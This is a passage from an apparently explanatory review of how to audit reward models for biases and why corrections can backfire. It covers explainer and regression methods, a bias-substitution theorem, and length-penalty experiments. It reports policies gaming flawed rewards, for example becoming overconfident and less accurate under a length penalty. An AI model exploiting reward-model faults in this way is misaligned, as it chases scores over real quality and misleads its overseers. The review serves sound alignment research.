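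Auditors with matched pairs could use the method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* to look for features that respond to triple spaces or an open code block, although the paper doesn't test formatting errors. Averaging over all tokens may help, because a fault in the middle of a response can show up more clearly in the average than at the last token. However, the classifiers learned from known edits, so the method is better suited to tracking a fault the audit has already found. The paper suggests monitoring such features during training.

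### Explaining scores in words

An auditor who reads high-scoring responses will form theories about why they scored well. The add-and-remove test that He and colleagues used to train RewardExplainer also measures how far to trust those theories.

A feature can reliably identify the response a reward model scores higher without causing the higher score. On the reward model FsfairX, a judge who saw only the two responses and an explanation naming such a feature could pick the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. Adding the feature raised the score in 65% of tests, and removing it lowered the score in 59%. Only 48% of explanations passed both tests, compared with 21% for an older method that chooses from a preset list of attributes.

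The explainer's advantage came from the reward model's feedback. When trained only to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, the same explainer passed both tests 32% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o.

Passing both tests is only modest evidence for a single explanation, because an edit with no systematic effect would move both scores in the predicted direction about a quarter of the time. The edit may also change more than intended. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer confusingly mentions that they have wings. To make the answer more direct, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so directness may explain only part of the increase. Favouring direct answers is not a fault either, so auditors still have to decide which of the confirmed preferences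 are undesirable.

Repairing reward models with the explanations helped some more than others. The older RM-Mistral-7B clearly improved, but a small second-generation Skywork model rose only from 76.9 to 78.0 on RewardHackBench. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 77.6. On off-topic content, the Skywork model scored 74.8 with either repair.

Regression is an alternative that takes less work because it doesn't require rewriting responses. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features of the responses in a preference dataset, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score when the others stayed the same. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. An earlier version of the model, not trained on that dataset, scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, so the comparison shows how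 training on the dataset changed the model's scoring. Auditors could apply the same method to formatting errors counted by a program. However, the estimates are correlations, and any quality missing from the labels can distort them.

### Why a repaired reward model can still fail

Suppose an audit finds a preference for long answers. Developers correct the reward model, test it again on the same responses and find that the preference has gone. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this result can't settle whether the correction will help or harm the policy. The argument runs as follows:

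1. Developers fit the correction to a fixed set of responses. They estimate how strongly the score depends on length and subtract that amount, so the dependence disappears from this set by construction.
2. Training uses different responses. It starts from a policy and moves it towards whatever scores higher.
3. Features go together in a policy's responses. Its longer answers may also be more accurate, or more cautious. Removing the reward for length therefore changes accuracy and caution as well, depending on how closely each goes with length in that policy's responses.
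4. The fixed set need not contain the same correlations. The same correction, with the same test results, can therefore help one policy and harm another.

The proof is a small example in which each response has three numerical features, called length, tone and quality. Only quality matters to users, but the reward model adds up all three. The features are uncorrelated in the fixed set, so the correction removes length and leaves tone plus quality.

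Suppose the starting policy's features follow a normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation matrix Σ. If the score gives the features weights c, their means under the optimal policy are Σc / β. Removing length from the score therefore changes mean tone by −1/β times the correlation between length and tone, and mean quality by −1/β times the correlation between length and quality. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

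| Starting policy | Correlation of length with tone | Correlation of length with quality | Change in tone | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and fixed set, so any statistic computed from the fixed set is the same in every row, even one that uses the true quality of every response. But the correction improves policies A and B and harms C and D.

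The paper calls policy C's outcome bias substitution because quality fell and another irrelevant feature, tone, moved. The definition counts movement in either direction, and here tone fell. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, tone would rise by 0.5, which is closer to the usual idea of optimisation switching from one bias to another.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also concerns predictions about the policy after a correction, so a matched-pair test that finds a preference for triple spaces is still valid evidence about the reward model.

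The proof also requires a fixed set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If auditors sample from the starting policy and know β, they can weight each response by exp(r / β) and estimate what the optimal policy would do. This works badly when optimisation favours rare responses. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of 1,000 responses and adds 1 point to the reward, and β is 0.1. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten faulty responses, which get 96% of the weight, so any estimate of the policy's other behaviour depends mostly on those ten.

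### Evidence from training and selection

The paper's main experiment uses the length penalty described earlier, which made a small Llama model overconfident. The reward came from the same Skywork model that favours triple spaces. The researchers trained four policies at each of three penalties, for 600 steps each.

| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Mean length in tokens | Stated confidence | Open trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
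|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The largest penalty would have passed an audit that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy. The fall in trivia accuracy is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the last row. The experiment is good evidence that a correction can do damage that such an audit misses, but weaker evidence that training pressure moved to confidence, because the researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident answers more strongly in the new policies' responses.

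They also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling with 64 responses per prompt. One correction estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it often overcorrected. For one Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, turning a mild preference for long answers into a stronger one for short answers. With another reward model, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

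The two measures disagree because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher or lower scores. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare responses only within a prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects them. Matched pairs automatically exclude these differences between prompts. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' mechanistic reward shaping, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on general requests. It improved the selected responses for four models and worsened them for the fifth.

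*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers re-tested them. Another 12 measured an improvement in the policy's responses but did not check for a stated list of other biases. The rest never measured the effect on the policy's quality.

### Repeat the audit as the policy changes

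The theorem covers audits that use a fixed set of responses, but auditors can also collect new responses from the policy as it trains and repeat the audit on those. The paper's second theorem shows that responses from policies trained with and without the correction are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the change in quality and the changes in other irrelevant features, so anyone who can measure these changes can tell which outcome occurred.

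Measuring what a reward model wrongly rewards is hard because auditors need an estimate of quality that doesn't share the model's preferences, and a list of features to watch. A feature missing from the list can still change unnoticed. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. An audit for formatting errors would also track the program's fault counts.

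The paper also recommends using at least two unrelated starting policies, since policies A to D differ only in their starting policy. Auditors should record the spread of scores before and after a correction. A correction that shrinks the scores effectively strengthens the KL penalty, so the policy may look better only because it has moved less from its starting point.

When a correction makes the policy worse, testing weaker versions of it can show why. If removing half of the length preference improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, length probably carried useful information, as it does for policy D.

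### Why benchmark accuracy is not an audit

A benchmark such as RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model gives the best of several fixed responses the highest score. It can't detect a preference for a fault that none of those responses contains, so a model that favours triple spaces can still rank first. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how far training moves the policy.

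Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to produce better policies, but the relationship is loose. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another experiment it cites, which compared four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run, so this example is suggestive at best.

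Some of a reward model's apparent errors may also be doubtful labels. The model that Revel and colleagues studied scored the rejected response higher in 26% of its own training pairs. An earlier version of the model had also disagreed with the human label in most of those pairs. Where both versions disagreed with the label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with it. Matched pairs with inserted faults largely avoid this problem, because the response with the fault, such as an unclosed code block, is known to be worse without asking annotators.
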